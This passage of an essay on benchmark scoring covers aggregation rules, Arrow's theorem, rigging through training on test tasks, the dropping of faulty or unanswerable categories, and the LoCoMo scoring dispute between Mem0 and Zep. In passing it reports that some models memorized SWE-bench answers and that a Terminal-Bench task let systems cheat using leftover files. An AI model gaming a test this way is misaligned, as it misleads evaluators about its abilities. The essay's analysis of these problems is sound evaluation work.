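$$W = \frac{1}{C} \sum_c \frac{\text{rivals beaten in category } c}{n-1}.$$

The Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century, gives a system $n-1$ points for first place in a category, $n-2$ for second and so on down to zero, then adds the points across categories. Without ties, a system's points in a category equal the number of rivals it beats there, so the two rules always produce the same ranking. Both give the narrow reading category from the start of this section as much influence as mathematics. But a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of 30 points if no other system scores in between.

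Both rules also make the order of two systems depend on who else is on the list. Consider systems X and Y in five categories, before and after a third system, Z, joins them:

| Category | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 78 | 60 |
| 2 | 75 | 72 | 50 |
| 3 | 70 | 69 | 55 |
| 4 | 60 | 66 | 63 |
| 5 | 50 | 58 | 54 |

Without Z, X wins three categories and Y wins two, so X leads by 3 points to 2. When Z is added, X and Y both beat it in the first three categories and gain a point in each. In the last two, Z ranks below Y but above X, so only Y gains a point in each. Y now leads X by 7 points to 6, although neither has changed and Z comes last with 2 points.

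Rofin and colleagues measured how often this happens on real leaderboards. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted the reversals, repeating this 50 times. Under the Borda count, the order changed about 8 times per run on GLUE and 5 times on SuperGLUE. It never changed under the arithmetic or geometric mean, because a system's mean doesn't depend on other systems' scores.

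### Majority votes and Arrow's theorem

A majority vote between each pair of systems removes the influence of third parties. X ranks above Y if it wins in more categories, whatever Z does. But majorities can go round in a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found examples in HELM's results for MMLU, the test with questions in 57 subjects. The voters in their study are metrics, such as accuracy, answering time and answer length, and not categories of question. In formal logic, three models came out as follows:

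| Place | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. No ranking of the three models is consistent with all three results.

The researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject counted if any three models formed a cycle under any three of six metrics, so cycles are easy to find, but this doesn't mean that most comparisons contain one. In a separate test, they ordered the 15 most accurate models in each subject by average rank, which is equivalent to the Borda count. Adding one more model reversed the order of at least one pair in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, the added model was Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others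 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Adding it dropped Opus from third place to fifth.

These figures would probably be lower if the voters were question categories, because a model that is good at one school subject tends to be good at others, whereas accurate models are often slow.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. With at least three systems and two voters, it is impossible to meet all of these conditions:

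- The rule produces a consistent order, with no cycles, from any possible combination of rankings.
- If every voter puts X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter settles every comparison alone.

Majority voting fails the first condition and the Borda count fails the third. The theorem does not apply to the arithmetic mean because the mean uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Using their size also makes the mean sensitive to spread and rescaling.

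Gordienko and colleagues reply that benchmarks rarely produce every possible combination of rankings. The best-known condition they use to avoid Arrow's result is single-peakedness. It holds if someone can line up the models, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each metric ranks models highest at one point on the line and progressively lower in either direction from it. With an odd number of metrics, majority voting then gives a consistent order and meets Arrow's other three conditions.

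The paper's tests covered 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU. Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 41 per cent of these combinations. The figure was 99 per cent for combinations that used only accuracy metrics, which measure nearly the same thing. On OpenML, where the metrics were accuracy, training time and testing time, only 4 of the 80 datasets met any of the paper's conditions, although 40 gave a consistent majority ranking anyway. An evaluator can therefore check the majority results directly, and publish a shortlist if they form a cycle.

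### How hard each rule is to rig

Developers can raise a model's score by training it on the benchmark's own questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would need to train on to put a given model first. They did this for 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. Here the voters are subjects or tasks. The table gives the median over all the models:

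| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a developer can raise a model's composite by focusing on the tasks with the most room for improvement. Going from 30 to 100 on two of the 24 tasks adds nearly 6 points. Under the mean win rate, a model that already beats 80 per cent of its rivals on a task can gain at most 20 percentage points on that task, however much its score rises. If the leader beats nearly every rival on nearly every task, a model must do the same to overtake it.

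The calculation assumes that training on a task produces a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores on other tasks, so real developers would probably need more tasks. But models near the top need fewer. On MMLU, 14 per cent of the models could reach first place with five subjects or fewer under the arithmetic mean, and 5 per cent could under the mean win rate.

The mean win rate resists this kind of rigging because it limits how much a model can gain in each task by raising its own scores. It can still be unstable, because it is calculated from the list of rivals and that list can change. In the earlier example, Y's developer could take first place by submitting Z, without training Y on anything.

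According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM first used the mean win rate because its tests were scored on different scales. In 2025 its Capabilities leaderboard switched to the mean score, partly because a model's win rate depended on which other models were in the comparison. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

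### Minimums and pass marks

A strong category can at least partly make up for a weak one under all the means and counts described so far, except when a zero score in one category makes a geometric mean zero. An evaluator who wants to prevent strong categories from offsetting weak ones can use the lowest category score as the composite or require a pass mark in every category.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, has used both a minimum and an average in its safety benchmark. *AILuminate* (2025), version 1.0 of the benchmark, sends a system prompts about hazards such as violent crime, hate and self-harm, and counts the unsafe responses. It then gives a grade for each hazard by comparing the system's rate of unsafe responses with that of a reference system. At most half the reference rate earns Very Good, less than 1.5 times earns Good, less than 3 times earns Fair, and anything higher is Poor.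 (Excellent requires an unsafe rate of no more than 0.1 per cent.)

The overall grade uses the same scale but pools the responses for all hazards, so it can hide a serious weakness. Suppose there are ten hazards with equal numbers of prompts, and the reference system gives unsafe responses to 1 per cent of the prompts for each. A system with a rate of 0.5 per cent on nine hazards and 5 per cent on self-harm has a pooled rate of 0.95 per cent. Its overall grade is Good, even though its grade for self-harm is Poor. The weakness is visible only in the separate hazard grades, which AILuminate also provides.

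*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a prototype that used a system's lowest hazard grade as its overall grade, to "minimize the risk that we overstate the safety" of systems. Five of the 13 systems received the worst overall grade, High risk. Three of those had that grade for every hazard, while the other two had a better grade for at least one hazard, which did not raise their overall grade.

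The minimum also reduced the effect of uneven prompt counts. Hate supplied 27,250 of the prototype's 43,090 prompts because the developers filled the same templates with the names of many groups. In a pooled score, hate would have had 63 per cent of the weight, compared with 4 per cent for suicide and self-harm.

Comparing each hazard with a reference is a form of rescaling. The prototype's reference rates ranged from 0.3 per cent for indiscriminate weapons to 3.0 per cent for sex-related crimes. A system with a rate of 1.5 per cent on both would have five times the reference rate for weapons and half the reference rate for sex-related crimes. The grades therefore show how a system compares with current ones, but a hazard that every system handles badly gets a lenient standard.

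Strict rules, such as requiring a system to pass every category, magnify chance errors. If a system has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten categories, and the errors are independent, its chance of passing all ten is only 60 per cent. Adding categories lowers that chance further, even if the system is no worse.

A milder rule adds up how far a system falls below a threshold in each category and ignores any surplus above it. Rofin and colleagues tested this rule on GLUE with a threshold of 95 per cent. Its ranking had the same winner as the arithmetic mean's and shared four of the top five systems, but none of the bottom five. Few scores exceed 95 per cent, however, so there was little surplus to ignore, and a lower threshold would show the difference between the two rules more clearly.

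## How dropping a category changes scores and rankings

When an evaluator drops a category from a composite, a system's score rises if the system did worse in that category than it did overall, and falls if it did better. The size of the change also depends on the category's weight. Call the dropped category $k$ and its weight $w$, and let $s_k$ be the system's score in it and $S$ the original composite. The other categories contribute $S - w s_k$ to the composite, and their weights sum to $1-w$. Dividing by $1-w$ scales those weights back up to one, so the change in the score is

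$$\frac{S - w s_k}{1-w} - S = \frac{w}{1-w} \times (S - s_k).$$

The multiplier $w/(1-w)$ is 0.11 for a category with 10 per cent of the weight, 0.33 for one with 25 per cent, and 1 for one with 50 per cent.

In the invented example, the unanswerable questions have 10 per cent of the weight under the micro average. System A scores 20 on them, 51 points below its composite of 71.0, so dropping them raises its composite by a ninth of 51, or 5.7 points. System B scores 80 on them, 6.6 points above its composite of 73.4, so dropping them lowers its composite by 0.7 points. Under the macro average, these questions have a third of the weight, and dropping them would raise A's score by 18.3 points and lower B's by 3.

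Whether the order changes depends on the gaps between the systems. Let $D$ be the leader's lead on the full composite and $d_k$ its lead in the dropped category. After the exclusion, its lead is

$$\frac{D - w\,d_k}{1-w},$$

which is negative when $w\,d_k > D$. The leader therefore loses first place to a rival if the dropped category supplied more than the whole of its lead. B leads A by 2.4 points, and the unanswerable questions supply 0.10 × 60 = 6 of them, with the other categories taking 3.6 back.

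Dropping a category can affect scores and rankings very differently. If every system scores 10 per cent in a category, for example, dropping it raises every composite that was above 10 per cent and slightly widens the gaps between systems, but their order stays the same.

### Leave-one-category-out tests

A leave-one-category-out test recomputes the ranking with each category removed in turn. Linzmayer and colleagues did this with the source datasets of AcuityBench, the test of medical urgency. Its 527 clear cases come from five existing datasets: 250 from HealthBench, 180 from PMR-Reddit (messages that patients posted on a medical forum), and 97 from three smaller datasets.

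Removing any one of the small datasets reversed the order of one of the 66 pairs of models. Removing HealthBench reversed five pairs and had the largest effect on scores, with Claude Haiku 4.5 falling the most, by 13.5 points, from 63.0 to 49.5 per cent. Haiku scored 78.0 per cent on HealthBench, where three-quarters of the cases are emergencies, on which the models score higher.

Removing PMR-Reddit changed the ranking more than removing HealthBench did, even though PMR-Reddit has less weight. It reversed the order of eight pairs of models and moved GPT-5-mini from third place to eighth. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracies that Linzmayer and colleagues report for each dataset.

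| Model | All cases (%) | PMR-Reddit only (%) | Without PMR-Reddit (%) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 1 to 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3 | 68.3 | 85.0 | 2 to 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 3 to 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2 | 70.6 | 80.7 | 4 to 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8 | 68.9 | 81.0 | 5 to 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 6 to 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 78.7 | 7 to 7 |
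| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8 | 53.9 | 79.5 | 8 to 6 |

GPT-5-mini's own score changed by only 0.2 points because it does about as well on the forum messages as on everything else. The five models that overtook it do much worse on the forum messages, so excluding those messages raised their scores by between 3 and 9 points. A developer who checked only its own model's score after the exclusion would have missed the drop of five places.

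Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first when the forum messages were excluded, and Linzmayer and colleagues reasonably describe the ranking as broadly stable. But Claude's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro shrank from 6 points to about half a point.

Removing PMR-Reddit also changed the mix of urgency levels. It contains more than half of the cases that can wait weeks or need no doctor, and without it the share of emergencies rises from 50 to 63 per cent. GPT-5-mini rarely overstates urgency, which helps it most on the less urgent cases. Its fall may therefore be due more to losing those cases than to anything particular to forum messages. Comparing models within each urgency level, with and without the forum messages, would separate the two effects.

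### Earlier studies of task subsets

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the scores of about 55 models on the eight SuperGLUE tasks and recalculated the average for every possible subset of tasks. Six different models ranked first across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks. For the top three or top five places, almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed from one another.

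Many of those models were variants of one design with, for example, a different activation function, so their scores were probably close together and their order easy to change. Choosing other tasks could change which of the stronger models ranked first, but three of the ten designs that Dehghani and colleagues examined more closely never reached the top five in any of the subsets they list.

They also examined Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs. In their analysis, BigBird ranked first on the five tasks combined. It still ranked first without the text classification task or the retrieval task, but without the ListOps task it fell to third, behind Sparse Transformer and Performer, neither of which had been in the top three on the full set.

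Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied an early version of HELM with 37 models and 16 core scenarios. They made 1,000 random draws of 16 scenarios, allowing repeats within each draw, and recalculated the results for each one. On average, a draw leaves out nearly six of the 16 scenarios and counts some of the others more than once, so this is a much harsher test than dropping a single category.

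Perlitz and colleagues concluded that a different but equally valid choice of scenarios could quite likely have changed HELM's scores, ranking and winner. Part of the effect came from the mean win rate, HELM's averaging rule at the time, so the finding does not carry over directly to benchmarks that average scores. They call dropping whole datasets to save computing time "ill-advised". Cutting the number of examples in every scenario to a tenth gave nearly the same ranking as the full benchmark, so an evaluator who needs a faster test should take fewer items from each category and keep all the categories.

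### Removing faulty tasks

An evaluator may also want to drop individual broken tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built a tool that uses a language model to inspect each task's instructions, software environment and marking. A major fault makes a task unsolvable, while someone with enough expertise could work around a minor one. Across 168 benchmarks and 34,285 tasks, the tool found major faults in 25.7 per cent of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1 per cent.

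One task in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, requires the agent to set up an old version of Windows so that another program can control the keyboard. The test accepts a connection only at one file path, which isn't in the instructions, so an agent could follow all of them and still fail.

Removing flagged tasks raised the average score by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, and by 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. It changed the rankings too, but the direction depended on how many tasks the researchers removed. These four SWE-bench Verified entries each combine an agent program with one or more language models:

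| Entry | All tasks | Without major faults | Without major or minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2 (1st) | 84.1 (1st) | 90.8 (1st) |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 (5th) | 81.3 (7th) | 87.5 (13th) |
| Warp | 75.6 (11th) | 79.7 (15th) | 88.3 (4th) |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 74.8 (15th) | 80.0 (14th) | 88.0 (7th) |

Warp drops four places under the narrower rule and climbs seven under the broader one. These moves look large partly because many scores are close. Under the broader rule, only 0.8 points separate fourth place from fifteenth. The top three entries are the same under both rules.

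By the exclusion formula, removing any set of harder-than-average tasks raises the average score, even if those tasks are fair, so higher scores alone do not show that the removed tasks were faulty. This objection applies especially to the broader rule, because a task that an expert could work around may be a good test of expertise.

Human reviewers fully confirmed 73 per cent of 56 major findings sampled from 12 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, where the tool could also read records of agents attempting the tasks, they confirmed 92 per cent of 25 findings. Access to those records might lead the tool to flag tasks simply because agents had failed them, but Wang and colleagues found that it also flagged many tasks that agents had passed. This reduces the concern, though a comparison with equally hard tasks that the tool had not flagged would be more convincing.

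They advise publishing scores that exclude the flagged tasks next to the original scores. That seems right, particularly while a quarter of the major findings in the wider sample have not been fully confirmed. Readers can then see how much of a system's score depends on the auditor's judgement.

### BERT without WNLI

Google's language model BERT took first place on GLUE in 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues reported an average of 82.1 for the larger version of BERT over eight of GLUE's nine tasks. They left out WNLI, the task about pronouns, because of known problems with how its data was constructed. Every trained system submitted until then had scored below the 65.1 per cent achievable by always giving the most common answer.

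The paper also gave the official score on all nine tasks, 80.5. Excluding WNLI therefore added 1.6 points, apart from small differences in how the two averages treat tasks with more than one metric. It raised the score of BERT's main rival, OpenAI's GPT, by more, from 72.8 to 75.1, which reduced BERT's lead from 7.7 points to 7.0.

This exclusion is fairly harmless because the researchers named the task, gave their reason, applied the same rule to the rival and reported the official score. GLUE is now mostly of historical interest.

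### SWE-bench Verified without 23 tasks

OpenAI left 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, or 4.6 per cent, out of GPT-5's score in August 2025. It had left out the same 23 four months earlier, but *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported both 54.6 per cent on the 477 problems that ran and 52.1 per cent with the missing 23 counted as failures. For GPT-5, OpenAI published only the score on the 477 problems, 74.9 per cent. Counting the missing 23 as failures would lower that to about 71.5 per cent.

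Leaving out 23 problems affected how GPT-5 compared with Claude Opus 4.1, which was released in the same week. Anthropic reported a score of 74.5 per cent on all 500 problems in *Claude Opus 4.1*. GPT-5 is 0.4 points ahead if its missing problems are left out, and 3 points behind if they count as failures. It would have had to solve about two-thirds of them to match Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500.

It might well have done so, as it solved three-quarters of the others. The two scores were too close to rank the models, especially since the companies also used different prompts and tools.

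The missing problems could be run. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic used only 489 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fixed the difficulties and used all 500 for later models. Epoch AI also notes that at least one run on the benchmark's public leaderboard solved 11 of the 16 problems that Epoch AI leaves out of its own tests.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. Its reviewers had found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems they examined. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

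OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 per cent of the full 500, and the 362 that the reviewers did not examine may include others.

The company's other reason was that models had seen the answers during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, puts Claude Fable 5 first with 95.0 per cent. If that score covers all 500 problems, the model passed 475, including at least 57 of the 82 that reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. Either the tests were less unfair than the reviewers thought, or the model had learned in training what the tests required. If it had, keeping the faulty problems gives it credit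 for memorized answers, and dropping them could lower its score relative to its rivals'.

### When an exclusion is justified

An exclusion is easiest to defend if the evaluator sets the rule before seeing any results, applies it to every system and publishes the totals with and without the excluded items. Setting the rule first matters because someone who has seen the results can nearly always find a respectable reason to drop a category in which a favoured system did badly. Applying the rule to every system keeps the comparison fair, and publishing both totals lets readers who disagree with the exclusion use the full total. How much each safeguard protects readers depends on the reason for the exclusion.

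Evaluators often discover faults in an answer key only after systems have failed the affected items, so they can't always set the rule for removing items in advance. The next best safeguard is for reviewers to judge items without knowing which systems passed them, and to examine successes as well as failures. Suppose a system passes 400 of 500 tasks, and a tenth of the tasks it passed and a tenth of those it failed are faulty. Removing all 50 faulty tasks leaves the score at 80 per cent. If reviewers look only at the failures, they remove 10 tasks and the score rises to 81.6 per cent, even though the faults are unrelated to the system's performance.

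Looking only at failures also misses faults that help systems pass. In one Terminal-Bench 2 task, the developers had left files in the environment that systems could use to cheat. They repaired that task and many others. Repairing a task is usually better than removing it because the benchmark still covers the same abilities, but the systems then have to be run again, at least on the repaired tasks.

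SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, was created by this kind of exclusion. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three experts judging each one separately, and kept 500 that had clear descriptions and suitable tests. Later reviews found faults in the new set, but because it had its own name, readers had no reason to mistake its scores for scores on the original benchmark.

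An evaluator can identify tasks that cannot be run by checking whether the benchmark's reference solutions pass on the available computers, which requires no AI system. If a task's reference solution fails, the evaluator should exclude that task for every system tested on those computers. The evaluator should also list the missing tasks and give the lowest and highest possible scores on the full benchmark. If the missing tasks have weight $w$ and the system scores $R$ per cent on the rest, these limits are $(1-w)R$ and $(1-w)R + 100w$. For GPT-4.1 they are 52.1 and 56.7. A system's lead over a rival is safe if its lower limit is above the rival's score or, if the rival also has missing tasks, above the rival's upper limit.

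A saturated category, in which every system scores close to full marks, does little to separate systems, and dropping it lowers all their overall scores. Suppose a category has 20 per cent of the weight and all systems score between 97 and 99 in it. A system with 98 in that category and 78 overall falls to 73 without it. Dropping the category can reverse only overall leads smaller than 0.4 points, so it is unlikely to favour any system. The main danger is that readers compare the new scores with old ones and think that systems have got worse. The publisher can prevent this by giving the benchmark a new version number and recalculating old results, and can still report the dropped category separately in case a later system does badly in it.

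A company can reasonably leave a category out of its composite score if the category falls outside the product's purpose and the company described that purpose before testing. For example, a company that sells a tool for English contracts doesn't need to include Japanese poetry. Leaving a category out for this reason is the same as giving it zero weight because users never make such requests. The description should determine which categories count, including whether to count those in which the product did well. The product's purpose is a poor reason to drop unanswerable questions from a test of document search, because users can't know in advance which of their questions the documents answer. Developers of memory systems have had a similar argument over the fifth category of the LoCoMo benchmark.

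If a company calculates a total from only the categories chosen for its product, it should give that total its own label and recalculate rivals' scores on the same categories. Otherwise it compares its product's score on its strongest categories with rivals' scores on all categories.

If every system scores zero in a category, dropping it raises each composite in the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. But it also removes the clearest evidence of what current systems can't do. Before dropping the category, evaluators should check whether a competent person can do the tasks. If so, the category should stay. Otherwise the tasks may be faulty, and evaluators should treat them like other broken tasks.

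Such a category can quickly become useful, as WNLI did. In 2018, trained systems did no better on it than giving the same answer every time, but by 2019 researchers had reached about 90 per cent on the pronoun problems it was made from. An average that still excluded those problems would have missed one of the largest improvements of that year.

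## The LoCoMo memory benchmark and its excluded fifth category

LoCoMo tests whether an AI system can answer questions about long conversations spanning many sessions. Companies that sell memory software for AI agents advertise their scores on it, and most of those scores leave out more than a fifth of the questions.

Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) created the benchmark in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. They had language models play characters, each with a set personality and a timeline of life events, and human annotators then checked and edited the dialogues. The ten conversations in common use have about 600 messages each and come with 1,986 questions in total, divided into five numbered categories. Some questions ask for a date, some for a stated fact and some for an inference. The fifth category, usually called adversarial, has 446 questions that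 the conversation is not supposed to answer. A system should recognise that the answer is missing and say so.

### Why most scores cover 1,540 questions

Without the fifth category, 1,540 questions remain. Mem0, a company whose software extracts and stores facts from conversations, did much to establish the practice of leaving it out. The company's paper *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) explains that the dataset had no reference answers for these questions, and that a system was expected to recognise them as unanswerable.

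The first part of this explanation is accurate. Tanguturi (2026), in *ATANT v1.1*, checked the data file and found that 444 of the 446 questions in the fifth category have an empty reference answer. But if, as the second part says, the right response is always that the conversation doesn't contain the answer, a marker can check for that response without a reference. The missing references are therefore a good reason to mark the category by a separate rule rather than drop it.

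Marking the fifth category by the same rule as the other four produces wrong scores. In a LoCoMo marking program from Mem0's public code, Tanguturi found a function that compares the system's answer with the reference and returns "False" if either is empty. A system that correctly declines to answer therefore gets the same mark as one that invents an answer. Even a perfect system could get credit for only 1,542 of the 1,986 questions, or 77.6 per cent. Every system would score close to zero on the fifth category, so including it would hardly change the ranking.

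This fault did not affect Chhikara and colleagues' published scores, because they left out the fifth category and relied mainly on an LLM judge. Tanguturi, whose company promotes its own benchmark, proposes a five-line fix that gives credit for declining to answer when the reference answer is empty.

The opposite mistake is just as easy. If a program looks for the reference text inside the system's answer and doesn't check for empty references, it passes every answer to a question whose reference is empty, because any text contains the empty string. AutoMem's developers found that a scoring bug had given their memory system a false 100 per cent on the fifth category. They now report 95.74 per cent with an LLM judge, and "N/A" when they run the benchmark without one.

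Other researchers have continued to exclude the category. Zheng, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks*, gave the missing references as their reason, while Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What is Missing*, said they were following existing work. By 2026, a product comparison from Mem0 described LoCoMo as a 1,540-question benchmark, and its competitor Zep gave the same number in *Agent memory built for production*. That is the correct count of the questions the companies included, but a customer unfamiliar with the dataset would not guess that another 446 were left out.

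The usual convention of excluding the fifth category can also lower a system's score. For example, a system that scored 70 per cent on the other 1,540 questions and 90 per cent on the fifth category would score 74.5 per cent on all 1,986, which is 4.5 points higher than its score with the category excluded.

### One category, two names

The usual LoCoMo score leaves out the fifth category. This raises the weight of the fourth category, which has 841 questions, from 42 to 55 per cent of the micro average. Researchers disagree about what to call the fourth category. Du and colleagues point out that the released question files give only category numbers, so each team has to match the names to the numbers itself.

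| Category | Questions | Share of 1,540 (%) | Name used by Chhikara and colleagues | Name used by Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 18.3 | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
| 2 | 321 | 20.8 | Temporal | Temporal |
| 3 | 96 | 6.2 | Multi-hop | Open-domain |
| 4 | 841 | 54.6 | Open-domain | Single-hop |

A single-hop question needs one message from the conversation, and a multi-hop question needs several. Open-domain questions require an inference beyond what the speakers said.

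Chhikara and colleagues don't give the number of questions in each category, but their results reveal which is which. They report 67.13 per cent for Mem0 on single-hop questions, 55.51 on temporal, 51.15 on multi-hop and 72.93 on open-domain, with an overall score of 66.88. The overall score works out only if the 841 questions are the open-domain ones:

$$\frac{282 \times 67.13 + 321 \times 55.51 + 96 \times 51.15 + 841 \times 72.93}{1540} = 66.88.$$

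The same four percentages would average 62.1 with the category names that Du and colleagues use. Zheng and colleagues also call the 841 questions single-hop, and Tanguturi calls them "narrative comprehension". The names in the table's last column seem to fit the content better, at least for category 3, because Tanguturi describes that category's questions as counterfactuals and inferences.

Mem0 itself appears to have switched category names. Its 2026 comparison page gives 92.3 per cent for single-hop questions, 93.3 for multi-hop, 76.0 for open-domain and 92.8 for temporal, with an overall score of 91.6. The category scores produce that overall score only if the 841 questions that the 2025 paper called open-domain are now called single-hop. Mem0's score rose by 19 points on those questions, from 72.9 to 92.3, and by 25 points on the 96 questions now called open-domain. Comparing the two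 open-domain scores, 72.9 and 76.0, would wrongly suggest a gain of only 3 points.

The size of the fourth category also affects the comparison between Mem0's two versions in the 2025 paper. The graph version, which stores facts as links between people, places and events, scored 68.44 per cent overall, 1.6 points more than the basic version. Both versions have a macro average of 61.7 per cent across the four categories. The graph version scores higher on categories 2 and 4 and lower on categories 1 and 3, so its overall lead depends on how many questions each category contains.

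### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

Zep also sells a graph-based memory system. Chhikara and colleagues tested it and reported a score of 65.99 per cent, slightly below both versions of Mem0. (Putting the whole conversation into the prompt, without a memory system, scored 72.90 per cent but took much longer per question.) Zep objected, ran the benchmark itself and announced a score of 84 per cent.

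On 8 May 2025 Deshraj Yadav, a co-founder of Zep's competitor Mem0, replied on GitHub under the title *Revisiting Zep's 84% LoCoMo Claim*. He put Zep's correct score at 58.44 per cent. In a passage that Tanguturi quotes, Yadav insisted that evaluators should divide the number of correct answers in categories 1 to 4 by the number of questions in those categories.

The two scores fit together if Zep counted its correct answers from all five categories but divided by the number of questions in only four:

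$$\frac{900}{1540} = 58.4\%, \qquad \frac{900 + 394}{1540} = 84.0\%, \qquad \frac{900 + 394}{1986} = 65.2\%.$$

The first fraction is Yadav's score, the second is Zep's, and the third is what Zep would have scored on the whole benchmark. The total of 1,294 correct answers is an inference from the 84 per cent and assumes that both companies were describing the same set of answers. The mistake is serious whatever the exact count, because a system that answered every question correctly would score 1,986/1,540, or 129 per cent.

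Zep acknowledged a calculation error and changed its score to 75.14 per cent, with a margin of 0.17. The corrected version of Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* still puts Zep 10 per cent ahead of Mem0, a relative difference that amounts to 6.7 percentage points over Mem0's graph version.

Neither Yadav's figure of 58.44 nor Zep's corrected 75.14 includes the fifth category, so it can't explain the remaining gap of 16.7 points, or about 257 questions. If the 84 per cent included 900 correct answers from the first four categories, as Yadav's figure implies, Zep must have got 88 per cent of the fifth category right. If it included 1,157, as Zep's corrected score implies, Zep must have got only 31 per cent of the fifth category right. Both companies could have cleared this up by publishing the number of correct answers in each category for each run.

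Zep also complained about how Mem0's researchers had set up Zep's system. It said they had given both speakers the role of "user", although the structure they chose is designed for one user and one assistant. They had also added each message's time to its text instead of using Zep's date field. And they had run searches one after another instead of in parallel, which would make Zep look slow but shouldn't affect its accuracy.

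In an outside check, Du and colleagues report 74.62 per cent for Zep using GPT-4o-mini, the same language model that Chhikara and colleagues used. This is close to Zep's own corrected score.

| Origin of the score | Zep's score (%) | Equivalent correct answers out of 1,540 |
|---|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues | 65.99 | 1,016 |
| Zep's first announcement | 84 | 1,294, apparently including the fifth category |
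| Yadav's recalculation | 58.44 | 900 |
| Zep, corrected | 75.14 | 1,157 |
| Du and colleagues | 74.62 | 1,149 |

The category scores suggest that dates did not reach Zep properly in Mem0's test. Zep scored 49.31 per cent on temporal questions in that test and 73.83 per cent in the one by Du and colleagues. This difference accounts for about 5 of the 8.6 points between Zep's two overall scores. It isn't proof, because Du and colleagues used a different judge and perhaps a later version of Zep. Their test was also somewhat more generous. The method that puts the whole conversation into the prompt scored 76.32 per cent in it, 3.4 points more than in Mem0's test.

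Yadav was right about the arithmetic, and Zep was probably right that Mem0 had set up Zep's system badly. Mem0 might have a similar complaint about Du and colleagues, who report 62.47 per cent for Mem0 with the newer GPT-4.1-mini, lower than the score Mem0 published with the older model.

### A lead that shrinks when the fifth category counts

In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026) report LoCoMo results with and without the fifth category. They compare their system, NMAFC, with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the original transcript and gives the relevant passages to a language model. NMAFC first turns the conversation into short factual statements and searches those, adding a few of the original messages. Both use the same language model to write the answers and the same LLM judge to mark them.

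The study covers 1,985 of the 1,986 questions, and its category names match those in Mem0's 2025 paper. The macro averages below are calculated from the category results.

| Category or average | Questions | NMAFC (%) | RAG (%) | NMAFC's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 281 | 50.9 | 45.6 | 5.3 |
| Temporal | 321 | 71.7 | 46.1 | 25.5 |
| Multi-hop | 96 | 57.3 | 44.8 | 12.5 |
| Open-domain | 841 | 79.8 | 80.3 | -0.5 |
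| Adversarial | 446 | 35.9 | 50.4 | -14.6 |
| Micro average, four categories | 1,539 | 71.4 | 64.6 | 6.8 |
| Micro average, all five | 1,985 | 63.4 | 61.4 | 2.0 |
| Macro average, four categories | 1,539 | 64.9 | 54.2 | 10.7 |
| Macro average, all five | 1,985 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 5.7 |

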